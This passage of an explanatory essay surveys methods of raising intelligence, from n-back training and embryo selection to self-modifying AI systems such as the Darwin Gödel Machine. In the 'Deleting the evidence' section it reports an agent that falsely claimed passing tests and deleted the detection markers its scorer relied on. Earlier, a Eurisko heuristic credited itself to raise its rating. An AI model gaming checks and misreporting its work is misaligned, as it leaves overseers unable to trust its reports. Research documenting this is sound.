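Adults still rewrite their synapses when they learn. Katherine Woollett and Eleanor Maguire (2011) scanned trainee taxi drivers before and after they spent several years memorizing London's streets. Those who qualified gained grey matter in the back of the hippocampus but did worse at redrawing a complicated figure from memory. Although the trainees chose which streets to study, they couldn't control which synapses changed, because that depends on local activity, such as whether one neuron fires just before another. Learning is therefore an example of what Koch calls blind modification.

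Researchers can target brain circuits more precisely in animals than in humans. In 2014, Sadegh Nabavi and colleagues switched a rat's fear memory off and on again by stimulating one pathway with light. They first had to modify the neurons genetically, and they targeted a whole pathway rather than individual synapses.

### Working-memory training

Working memory lets a person keep a few things in mind while using them. People with better working memory tend to score higher on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on prior knowledge. This suggested that training working memory might improve fluid intelligence.

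Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported in 2008 that practising a memory game improved young adults' scores on tests of fluid intelligence. In the game, called dual n-back, a square appears in a new position every few seconds while a voice reads out a letter. The player has to signal when the position or the letter matches the one from *n* steps earlier, and *n* rises as the player improves. After 8 to 19 days of practice, at about 25 minutes a day, the players had improved more on the tests than people who had not trained. Those who practised for more days gained more.

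But the comparison group had done nothing, so some of the gain might have come from the players' expectations or extra effort. In 2013, Thomas Redick and colleagues had a second group practise a different game, and found that 20 sessions of dual n-back improved neither fluid intelligence nor any other ability they tested. *Working memory training shows immediate and long-term effects on cognitive performance*, a study of children, also found no significant gain in fluid intelligence. Jaeggi had found a gain in children only after separating those who improved a lot at the game from those who improved a little, and the newer study found none when it made the same split. Such a split is weak evidence anyway, because children who try harder may do better at both the game and the test.

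Many of these studies were also too small, as *Reliable gains?* argues. A 2015 meta-analysis by Jacky Au and colleagues pooled 20 studies of n-back training and estimated that it raised fluid intelligence by 0.24 standard deviations, or between 3 and 4 IQ points. If that is the true effect, a study with 20 people in each group has about a 12% chance of detecting it. An 80% chance would require about 270 people in each group. Small studies that do detect an effect also tend to exaggerate it, because only a large difference is statistically significant in a small sample.

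A larger meta-analysis covered 87 studies of working-memory training. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* reports that the effect was about 0.8 standard deviations (12 points on the IQ scale) on tasks like the trained ones, 0.3 (4.5 points) on other tests of working memory, and on average less than 0.1 (1.5 points) on reasoning, verbal ability, reading comprehension and arithmetic.

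Some researchers still argue that the training transfers to other tasks. *Working Memory Training in Schizophrenia and Healthy Populations* cites several studies in which n-back training helped with new problems. But an analysis that combined earlier meta-analyses, summarized in *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer*, supports the sceptics. Players probably learn methods that suit the game but are useful in few other tasks. Some of the programmes lasted only 10 or 12 hours in total, so they do not rule out an effect from much longer training.

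### Stimulants and electric currents

Drugs act on the whole brain at once. Stimulants such as methylphenidate (Ritalin) raise the levels of dopamine and noradrenaline, chemicals that affect attention and motivation, but they do not add knowledge or change a chosen circuit. In 2020, Carl Roberts and colleagues combined trials in which healthy adults took a single dose of a drug and then did cognitive tests. On average, methylphenidate improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations, and modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, improved it by 0.12. They found no significant effect for amphetamine. The gains disappear as the drug wears off.

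Much of the effect people notice from stimulants may be increased effort. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 healthy adults one of three stimulants or a placebo in each session, and asked them to fill a knapsack with the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. On the drugs, people spent longer on the problems and moved more items in and out, but the sets they chose were worth slightly less on average.

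Electrical stimulation has a similar record. The most common method passes a weak current between electrodes on the scalp. Jared Horvath and colleagues (2015) pooled studies of single sessions in healthy adults and found no reliable effect on any cognitive measure. One reason may be that little of the current reaches the brain. Measurements by Buzsáki's group on human cadavers suggest that the skin and skull divert about three quarters of it.

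Currents that alternate in time with the brain's own rhythms have looked more promising. In 2019, Robert Reinhart and John Nguyen stimulated people in their sixties and seventies for 25 minutes, and their working memory improved to about the level of people in their twenties for at least the next 50 minutes. A later study found that four days of sessions produced gains that lasted a month. If these results hold up, the method could help many older people. But restoring a rhythm that has weakened with age doesn't show that the same method can raise a healthy young adult above her usual best.

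### A year of school

Schooling has much better evidence behind it than any of these. People with more education have higher IQs, but that could be because clever children stay at school longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018), a meta-analysis of 42 datasets with more than 600,000 people, included only studies that used one of three methods to try to separate this effect from the effect of schooling itself.

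| How the studies isolated the effect of schooling | IQ points per extra year |
|---|---|
| Compare people with different amounts of education after adjusting for an earlier test score | 1.2 |
| Compare people before and after a law raised the school-leaving age | 2.1 |
| Compare children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 |

Norway provided a particularly good natural experiment of the second kind when it added two years of compulsory schooling in the 1960s, because districts made the change at different times. Young men scored about 3.7 points higher on military tests for each extra year of schooling.

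The lowest figure may still be too high. Suppose two children get the same score at 11, and only one goes to university. Because every test contains some error, the future student was probably a little more able than her score showed, and her later lead will look like an effect of university. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* corrects for this and finds a smaller benefit from higher education. The highest figure comes from children of about 10, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no studies that checked whether the gain lasted into adulthood. In the studies of school-leaving laws, the effect was still present at around age 70.

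Multiplying these figures by twelve would not give a reliable estimate for twelve years of school. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob know of no rigorous test of whether the gains from successive years add up, and they suspect that later years bring less. Most people in rich countries have also already had the easiest of these gains.

It is less clear what schooling improves. *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) studied 6,567 children aged 9 to 11 and found that schooling raised working memory and fluid intelligence as well as knowledge. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* compared people's test scores at 11 and at about 70, and its results fit gains in particular skills better than a gain in general ability. If school makes children better at learning everything, it improves the improver, in Yudkowsky's terms, though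 only once per person. If it teaches a set of widely useful skills, it is closer to adding good content. Either way, teachers choose the lessons without knowing which synapses will store them.

### Brain–computer interfaces

A brain–computer interface connects the brain to a machine instead of changing the brain itself. The most successful ones record activity in the parts of the cortex that control speech or the hands. When a paralysed person tries to speak, a program learns to convert this activity into words.

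In 2023, Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford reported that a woman with motor neurone disease could communicate in this way at 62 words a minute, with about one word in four wrong. Another team reached 78 words a minute with a different patient. In 2024, a third team achieved about 97% accuracy at roughly 32 words a minute. Ordinary conversation runs at around 150 words a minute. By the method Zheng and Meister used for the typist, 62 words a minute is about 5 bits a second even if every word is right, half the rate of someone typing at 120 words a minute.

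A brain-computer interface can greatly help someone who cannot speak, but it gives a healthy person nothing that a keyboard doesn't already provide. It detects decisions the brain has already made, so a better interface would shorten the delay between deciding and acting but would not improve or speed up the decision itself. Most of the learning also happens in the decoding program, which engineers can retrain.

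An implant that sends signals into the brain could do more. Cochlear implants already restore some hearing to deaf people. In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded the hippocampal activity of epilepsy patients during a memory test, then stimulated the hippocampus with patterns modelled on the activity from their successful trials. The patients' memory improved by about a third. Sotala mentions a further possibility, the *exocortex*, an implant that would gradually take over some of the cortex's work. If it worked, engineers could upgrade it like any other machine, and so upgrade that part of the person's mind. Nobody has built one, and its designers would first need to know what the replaced tissue does.

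### Choosing among embryos

All these methods start with a brain that already exists. Embryo selection comes closest to changing the brain's design, although it only chooses among designs produced by chance. In in vitro fertilization (IVF), doctors fertilize several eggs outside the body. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a score for some trait, and the parents can use the scores to decide which embryo to implant first.

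Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly. A *polygenic score* counts the variants a person carries and weights each by how strongly it goes with the trait in a large sample of other people. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, modelled how much parents would gain by choosing the embryo with the highest score. On their assumptions, the expected gain over an average embryo is

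G = σ × *r* × *m*ₙ / √2.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the trait, which is 15 points for IQ, and *r*² is the share of the variation between people that the score explains. The highest of *n* random draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, *m*ₙ standard deviations above the mean, which is 1.16 for five draws and 1.54 for ten. The formula divides by √2 because only half of the genetic variation in a population occurs within families, so siblings differ from each other less than strangers do.

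The score that Karavani and colleagues used explained 4.3% of the variation in IQ, so *r* is 0.207. With five embryos, a typical number for one IVF cycle, the gain is

15 × 0.207 × 1.16 / 1.41 ≈ 2.6 points,

close to the average of about 2.5 that Karavani and colleagues give.

The table shows the effect of using more embryos or a better score. Its last column assumes a perfect score for a trait that is 60% heritable.

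| Embryos | Score explains 4.3% | 14% | 19% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 10.0 | 11.6 | 20.6 |

Choosing from a hundred embryos instead of ten raises the gain by only about 60%, while using a score that explains four times as much of the variation doubles the gain. Better scores therefore help more than extra embryos, but the share of variation they explain can't exceed the trait's heritability.

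These are averages, and individual children vary widely around them. Karavani and colleagues calculated a favourable case with ten embryos, assuming that the parents' IQs and a much better genetic score together capture everything heritable. The chosen child would have an expected IQ of 106, with a 95% range of 88 to 125 and about a one in four chance of being below average.

Researchers also tested the idea on 28 large families with adult children, using height because genetic scores predict it much better than they predict intelligence. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only 7 families and was shorter than the siblings' average in 5.

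### What the companies sell

Parents can already pay to have embryos screened for intelligence. In June 2025, the New York company Nucleus Genomics announced a $5,999 screening service whose traits included intelligence, eye colour and left-handedness. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* dismissed it as more marketing than science. One patient told CBS News, in *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, that she had paid about $10,000, mainly in the hope of having a healthy child. A competitor, Herasight, screens for IQ, height and longevity (Stein, 2026, *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*). *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports Herasight's claim that choosing by its longevity index gives most people one to four extra years of healthy life.

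Nucleus released a new model in September 2026. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that the advertised "14 IQ points" is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. The expected gain from choosing the best embryo over an average one is half that, about 7 points. With five embryos, it is about 5 points. The company says its score explains about 19% of the variation between siblings. Putting 19% into the formula above gives similar gains of 7.1 and 5.4 points, so the company and its critics agree on how to calculate the gain but disagree about the accuracy of the score.

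A common objection is that scores look better than they are because they also reflect family effects. Parents who pass on certain variants may also provide more books or live in richer neighbourhoods. Emily Merchant of UC Davis points out that a score for educational attainment explained about 15% of the variation among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* describes these effects as especially strong for cognitive and educational traits. Embryos from the same couple would grow up in the same family, so only the sibling figure matters. Nucleus answers this objection by testing its score on about 40,000 siblings, and *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* reports a test of another new score on 4,642 pairs.

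*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* argues that even a perfect score built from common variants could explain only 14% of the variation in IQ within families, which would limit the gain from choosing among ten embryos to about 6 points. Nucleus's claim of 19% may be compatible with that limit, because Nucleus adjusted its figure for the unreliability of the short reasoning test that the siblings had taken. Its 19% therefore refers to the ability behind the test scores, while the critics' 14% refers to the scores themselves. The essay also notes that in several studies, variants that seem to raise a trait in children seem to lower it when the parents carry them. Nobody has a good explanation for this, which suggests that the polygenic scores contain errors researchers don't yet understand.

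Selecting for higher IQ could also have side effects. Karavani and colleagues note that variants linked to higher IQ are also linked to autism and anorexia. Parents who select for several traits gain less on each. With four unrelated traits weighted equally, the gain on each is half what it would be if they selected for that trait alone. The scores are also less accurate for people whose ancestry differs from that of the mostly European original sample.

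In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine's committees concluded that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening. Other professional bodies have given similar warnings, according to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*. A week before Nucleus launched its new model, the advertising industry's watchdog recommended that the company stop implying it could identify the smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal.

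The new scores may well be much better than those of 2019, but researchers have tested them only on people who were not screened as embryos. The first child known to have been born after polygenic screening is still at primary school.

### Twenty-five years per round

A human generation takes about 25 years. Sotala notes that a child needs two to three decades before it can do productive work, depending on the job. If parents selected an embryo this year and the child became a geneticist who improved the selection method, the first children to benefit would be born around 2050.

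AI companies release new models every few months. OpenAI went from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6 in six years, about a quarter of a human generation. If a new model appears every six months, there will be 50 rounds of improvement in one generation. Even if each round improved some measure by only 2%, the total improvement would be a factor of 2.7. A gain of 7 IQ points per generation is about 0.3 points a year. If the method kept working, four generations would gain 28 points in a century, but the gains would not compound, and no round would be larger or quicker than the one before.

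One reply from optimists is that small changes in the average have large effects at the top. If everyone's IQ rose by 7 points, about four times as many people would score above 145, and such people may do a disproportionate share of the research that improves the next round. But the gain depends on how many parents take part. *Embryo selection*, a long and generally favourable analysis, says it is unlikely that more than about 10% of Americans would ever use IVF for this purpose. If 10% did, the number of people above 145 would rise by about a third. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight says in diyhpl.us' *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?* that most parents don't simply pick the embryo with the highest predicted IQ, which would shrink the effect further.

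Another reply is that the predictors have improved faster than the sceptics expected. In 2019, Karavani and colleagues estimated that a gain of 7 points from ten embryos would require genetic data from about ten million people. Nucleus claims the same gain with data from about 500,000, although its adjustment for test reliability accounts for part of the difference.

Selective breeding can change a trait greatly. In a study by Martin Zuidhof and colleagues (2014), chickens of a 2005 breed weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks as chickens of a 1957 breed that ate the same feed. The physicist Stephen Hsu argues from such results, and from the huge number of genetic variants that affect intelligence, that human intelligence could rise far beyond anything seen so far. Karavani and colleagues cite the same kind of breeding as a warning, because fast-growing chickens and high-yielding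 cows have serious health problems.

The best case for compounding comes from a proposal to remove the 25-year wait between generations. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2014) considered growing eggs and sperm from the stem cells of a selected embryo, using them to make new embryos, and selecting again. Several generations could then pass in a laboratory within a few years. They estimated that five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos might add up to 65 IQ points, assuming that a genetic score could capture all the heritable differences in intelligence. Scientists have made working eggs from stem cells in mice, but Karavani and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the technique was not close to use in people. Editing embryos' genes could also get around the limits of selection, but Anomaly told SynBioBeta, in *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos*, that editing many genes at once "may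 be quite a few years away".

Growing generations in a dish would speed up selection but not testing. Researchers build a polygenic score from adults whose genomes fall within the usual human range. After five rounds of selection, an embryo would have a combination of variants that no adult has ever had, and the score might be wrong about it in ways nobody could check in advance. Chicken breeders can weigh their birds after eight weeks and correct their mistakes in the next generation, but someone breeding better scientists would have to wait more than twenty years to find out whether the method worked.

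## Programs that rewrite their own code or weights

A program can write a changed version of itself, test it the same day and delete it if it does worse. Researchers have built such programs since around 1980, but for decades the programs soon stopped improving. Language models that can write code have made the idea practical, although most of the resulting systems rewrite the scaffold around a model and leave its weights unchanged.

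### Eurisko and the Gödel machine

In 1976 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat finished AM, a program that searched for interesting mathematical ideas by following about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. AM began with simple ideas about sets and got as far as prime numbers before it slowed down. Lenat blamed the heuristics, which suited sets better than numbers, and AM could not revise them. In his next program, Eurisko, he stored the heuristics in the same form as the ideas they worked on, so a heuristic could rewrite another heuristic or itself.

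Eurisko's best-known success was designing a fleet of spaceships that won a national war-game tournament in 1981. Eurisko won again the next year under new rules. Lenat had reviewed the program's results each morning and steered it, and he estimated that he deserved about 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%. Each of Eurisko's heuristics had a rating that rose when it contributed to a valuable discovery. One new heuristic reached nearly the highest rating by looking for valuable discoveries and adding its name to their lists of contributors. Lenat had to put a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not change it.

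Hall (2007) writes in *Self-improving AI* that AM and Eurisko came closer than other early programs to the kind of learning their field wanted, but then "ran out of steam". Failures like these led many researchers to call unlimited self-improvement the *bootstrap fallacy*. Lenat and John Seely Brown explained the failures by the way the programs represented what they changed. AM's ideas were very short pieces of Lisp code, and a small change to one often produced another meaningful piece of mathematics. Heuristics were longer, and small changes to them mostly produced nonsense.

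Hall doubts that this shows a general limit. Evolution also makes changes and builds on the ones that work, so by the same reasoning it should have stopped at single-celled life. Something must have kept the search manageable as organisms grew more complex, and he thinks programmers might find an equivalent for software.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he proposed in 2003, does not rely on trial and error at all. In *Goedel Machines*, he describes a program with two parts. One part deals with the world. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the computer, the program's own code, the environment and a utility function, which scores outcomes. It is looking for a proof that

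expected utility of making this rewrite now > expected utility of continuing to search.

When the machine finds such a proof, it makes the rewrite, which can replace any part of its software, including the part that searches for proofs. The right-hand side already includes the value of any better rewrites the machine might find later, so it never accepts a small gain that would prevent a larger one. It can replace its utility function only if it proves that the replacement is useful under the current one, which rules out Eurisko's kind of cheating.

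A Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement that it can't prove useful, which in practice rules out nearly all of them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a tool for running tests, which might help one coding agent and confuse another, depending on how developers trained the underlying model. A better theorem prover would not help, because nobody has axioms from which to deduce how a particular language model will respond to a new tool. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that a feasible version of the Gödel machine could not be built until powerful language-model agents arrived, and the versions built since then do not require proof.

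### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead of proving that it is useful. It starts with a single coding agent made up of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a short prompt, a tool for running commands and an editor that can only overwrite whole files. Everything except the language model is Python code that the agent can edit. The system keeps every working version in an archive and repeats five steps.

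1. Choose a parent from the archive.
2. Give another model, OpenAI's o1, the parent's code and the record of a task it failed. This model writes a proposal for one general improvement, in the form of a request to a software team.
3. Have the parent carry out the proposal on a copy of its own code. The edited copy is the child.
4. Test the child on 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, test it on 50 more, and give the most promising children another 140.
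5. Add the child to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The chance of choosing an agent as a parent is proportional to

*w* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*),

where α is the share of tasks it solved and *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, while one that solves a fifth gets about 0.05. But once the better agent has nine working children, its weight also falls to 0.05. The rule thus favours good agents without giving up on the others. This paid off, because two ancestors of the best agent had scored worse than their own parents.

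Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent must fix real problems from Python projects so that hidden tests pass. In Polyglot, it mostly has to write a single file from scratch in one of six programming languages. The share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot.

The changes behind these gains were ones a competent engineer might make. The agent got an editor that could show selected lines and replace a single passage. It also began to attempt a task several times, with a record of what it had already tried, and to have a model pick the best attempt.

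### Which parts of the loop mattered

Zhang, Hu and colleagues removed parts of the system to find out what caused the gains. The Polyglot figures in this table come from a sample of 50 tasks, so they differ from those for the full benchmark.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
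| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row matters most for recursive self-improvement. In that version, the original agent wrote every edit, so the improver never got better. Scores still rose by 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full system. More than half the gain on each benchmark therefore came from ordinary search by an unchanging improver.

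The rest may well have come from better improvers. In the full system, 51% of the children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every change. Three runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the 10-point lead is unlikely to be luck. The 11-point lead on SWE-bench is less certain, because a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points even on 200 tasks. The full system also had a larger budget. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for a run without self-improvement or without the archive.

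Removing the archive worsened results much more than removing self-improvement did. Without the archive, a bad edit became the starting point for the next one. The fourth row shows a setup that imitates SICA, an earlier self-improving coding agent. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), SICA uses the best agent so far to make the next change.

Changing the language model could raise an agent's score more than all 80 rounds had. On Polyglot, the agents had used OpenAI's o3-mini. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the original agent, it solved 35.6% of the full benchmark, more than the evolved agent had solved with o3-mini. Switching to the evolved scaffold then added only 1.2 points. The scaffold mattered much more on SWE-bench, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19% of the tasks in the original agent and 59.5% in the evolved one. A better scaffold seems to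 help most when the old one limits the model. The original probably did so on SWE-bench because the tasks require small changes to large files, and its editor could only overwrite whole files.

### Deleting the evidence

Like Eurisko, the Darwin Gödel Machine found a way to cheat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reported that it had run a set of tests and that they had all passed, when it had not run anything. Zhang, Hu and colleagues therefore ran the system for 150 rounds with a new score, from 0 to 2, for preventing such false reports. The agent's code added markers to the log whenever it used a tool. If these markers appeared in the model's own text, the scoring program counted that as a fake tool call.

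One agent scored 1.67 without cheating, partly by removing text about tool calls that had never happened. Another got a perfect 2.0 after only two changes in its lineage. It had deleted the code that added the markers the scoring program looked for, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the program found none even though the model could still make up its test results.

The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and they report that cheating was more common when the code was visible. They caught this case by reading the changes. In the main experiments, they found no sign of agents tailoring their code to the hidden tests, although o1 had access to those tests when it wrote its proposals.

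The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the language model's weights, the tests, the rule for choosing parents or the instructions to o1. In principle, an agent that can write Python could also rewrite the program that trains its model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues left this for future work because training a large model takes a lot of computing power.

### AlphaEvolve and SEAL

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has changed a small part of the training process for successors to the language models it uses. An engineer gives it a program, marks the parts it may change and supplies an automatic test. Google's Gemini models suggest edits, and the system stores the best versions and includes them when it prompts the models for more edits.

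One of these programs determines how Google's chips split up large matrix multiplications, which take up much of Gemini's training time. AlphaEvolve found a version that made these multiplications 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The change does not affect what Gemini learns. If each generation of models found another 1%, it would take 69 generations to halve the training time. Alexander Novikov and colleagues, who built AlphaEvolve, called such gains moderate and said that each round of improvement takes months.

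SEAL changes the weights themselves. Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT built it in 2025 from a small open model, Qwen2.5, with 7 billion weights. The model reads a passage and writes notes on what follows from it. An ordinary training procedure then adjusts the weights to fit the notes:

θ′ = Train(θ, notes).

The researchers ask the model, using the new weights θ′, questions about the passage without showing it the text. If it answers better than before, they reward it for writing those notes. This teaches the model to write notes that are good to learn from.

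Before this training, the model answered about 33% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone hardly helped. Training on its own notes raised the score to 39.7% when it hadn't practiced writing them, and to 47.0% after two rounds of practice. The latter score was slightly above the 46.3% it reached with notes by GPT-4.1, a much more capable model.

SEAL also forgets. When Zweiger and colleagues trained it on one passage after another, its answers about earlier ones got steadily worse, because each update changed weights that earlier learning depended on. Brains have the same problem but cope with it much better. The researchers could recover the earlier learning by restoring an old copy of the weights, but they would lose whatever the model had learned since, and SEAL had no way to keep both.

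### Changing the improver and the test

The first successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine changed how it chooses parents. An agent's own score turns out to be a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, by Wenyi Wang, Schmidhuber and colleagues, therefore pools an agent's results with those of all its descendants:

successes of the whole family / attempts by the whole family.

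Suppose one agent solves 30 of 60 tasks, but each of its five children solves only 15. Together, this family solves 105 of 360, or 29%. Another agent solves only 24, but each of its five children solves 36, so its family solves 204 of 360, or 57%. The new rule ranks the second agent higher. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes this as an approximation to the original Gödel machine, because it evaluates a change by its later results. The same survey covers Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

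*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces agents that can edit the part of themselves that makes improvements. The Darwin Gödel Machine depended on writing code and improving a coding agent being much the same skill. An agent that got better at writing poetry, by contrast, would not get better at editing its own code. A hyperagent combines the part that does the task and the part that proposes and makes changes in a single program, which can rewrite all of itself except the language model.

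The researchers tested whether the improver had improved by letting hyperagents evolve on two tasks, predicting which papers a conference would accept and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They then froze the evolved improvers and gave each 50 attempts to build a grader for olympiad mathematics, a task they had not evolved on. The best graders reached a median accuracy of 63%, while those built by the original improver scored zero. Moving the evolved improver without the rest of the program gave 62%.

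This is the best evidence from any of these systems that a program has become better at improving programs. But the original agent scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the advantage may have come from knowing to fix that. The advantage also shrank with time. Hyperagents with a head start improved faster, but after 200 rounds of self-rewriting they reached 64%, compared with 61% for those without one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

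The system still could not change the tests. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets part of the test evolve too. It divides the search into periods. In each one, a fixed AI grader helps judge the agents while rival graders compete on examples that people or objective tests have already labelled. When the period ends, the machine adopts the best grader and erases the scores that depended on the old one. If every grader's measured accuracy is within η of its true accuracy on the labelled examples, the new grader can be worse than the old one by at most 2η.

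The researchers tested this on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the language model. They compared it with a version of the Huxley-Gödel Machine that had an editable improver but fixed tests. The table shows the share of held-out tasks solved with higher and lower reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra in a simple scaffold | Evolved with fixed tests | Evolved with changing graders |
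|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

At low effort, the Red Queen system's agent beat the simple scaffold by 13 points. At high effort its lead was less than 3 points, and the agent evolved with fixed tests had no lead. Both searches ran at low effort, so a search at high effort might have found more improvements. But the pattern suggests that the evolved scaffolds largely add reasoning that a model can also do without them when it has more time. The evolved agents' scores are all multiples of 1/28, which would fit a set of only 28 held-out tasks. If so, the two evolved agents were two tasks apart at low effort.

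The system with fixed tests stopped finding better programmers partway through its run, while the Red Queen system kept improving for longer. The Red Queen system's results were weaker on tasks that a computer can't check. Its best agent for writing olympiad proofs scored 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a system designed by people. But one of the three graders had evolved alongside that agent, and without this grader the agent scored 4.03 and the human-designed system scored 4.08.

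The system also wrote scientific papers, and a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of them, compared with 21.8% of those by the system with fixed graders. The reviewers' acceptance rates for the same writer ranged from 5% to 86%, and no human reviewed the papers. Iacob and colleagues found that a reviewer evolved in the ordinary way accepted papers by AI up to 1.9 times as often as papers by people. They corrected this by rewarding later reviewers for rejecting AI papers that an earlier one had accepted, but the corrected reviewer was less accurate overall.

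A changing test can therefore delay the levelling off. An intelligence explosion would need rounds of improvement that keep getting larger or faster, and none of these systems has shown that. In their work on introspection, Zhang and colleagues likewise conclude that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own underlying ability to improve. The hyperagents' success on a new task comes closest to a counterexample.

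| System | What changed | Who or what proposed changes | Who or what judged them | What it could not change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | Its heuristics and ideas | Its heuristics | Its own ratings, and Lenat | A small protected core |
| Gödel machine (theory only) | Any part of its software | Its proof searcher | A proof | Anything it can't prove worth changing |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent's scaffold | o1 proposed, the agent wrote the code | Coding tests | Language model, tests, selection rule, instructions to o1 |
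| AlphaEvolve | Code that engineers had marked | Gemini models | Automatic tests | The rest of the program, the tests, Gemini's weights during a run |
| SEAL | The model's weights | The model, by writing notes | The researchers' questions | Training procedure, questions, network layout |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | An agent's scaffold | The agent | Coding tests, pooled by family | Language model, tests, search rule |
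| Hyperagents | The scaffold, including the improver | The agent | Tests for each task | Language model, tests, selection rule in the main experiments |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | The scaffold and the AI graders | An editable improver | Tests and evolved graders | Language model, labelled examples, scoring program |

### Did any of them inspect itself?

All the language-model systems make changes and test them, but most of the changes are not random. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 reads the agent's code and a record of what went wrong before it proposes a change. Using this information is probably the main reason these systems got further than Eurisko. Random changes to a long program nearly always break it, but about half of the modified agents the Darwin Gödel Machine produced could still edit code.

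The hyperagents also began to keep their own records. One wrote programs to track its scores and stored notes on what had worked. In a note from the 66th round, it wrote that the previous change had overcorrected, so that it now accepted 94% of the conference papers and its accuracy had fallen from 61% to 52% in two rounds. The agent then gave itself stricter criteria for rejecting papers. This looks like a reflexive modification by Koch's definition, because a record of how the system worked helped cause the change.

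A person does much the same when she reviews her marking, sees that she has been too generous and writes a stricter checklist. The hyperagent inspected its prompts, tools and past results. Its records contain no description of the network that read the papers and wrote the notes. None of the systems in the table examined a language model's weights or activations to decide what to change. SEAL did change weights, but the model only chose the text to learn from, and the optimizer calculated which weights to adjust.

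None of the systems that researchers have built on language models depended on an accurate understanding of itself either. Whether or not o1 had diagnosed a failure correctly, the resulting edit survived and was more likely to have descendants if it raised the score, while later rounds mostly passed over edits that did not help.

A program's ability to change itself also depends on what its developers allow. The researchers ran the Darwin Gödel Machine in a closed environment with time limits, and gave it write access to one folder of Python code. A model does not have access to its own weights just because it is software. SEAL could update its weights because the Chinese company Alibaba had published them and the researchers had connected the model to a training program. The Claude model in the Darwin Gödel Machine could not update its weights, because the researchers used it over the internet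 and only Anthropic had them.

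## How knowledge is shared and kept

A program can pass on its improvements as a file, whereas a person must teach others what she has learned or it is lost when she dies. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, sees this as a main reason digital systems may overtake people.

### Mortal and immortal computers

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) explains that digital computers use a lot of energy and need very precise manufacturing so that the same model can run in exactly the same way on any of them. If one machine breaks, its owner can load the model's file onto another, which is why Hinton calls such a model immortal.

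An analog computer, which works with continuous quantities such as voltages, could learn to exploit the quirks of its own parts and would use far less power than a digital one. But what it learned would work only on those parts and would be lost with them. Hinton calls this kind of computation mortal, and he thinks brains work this way.

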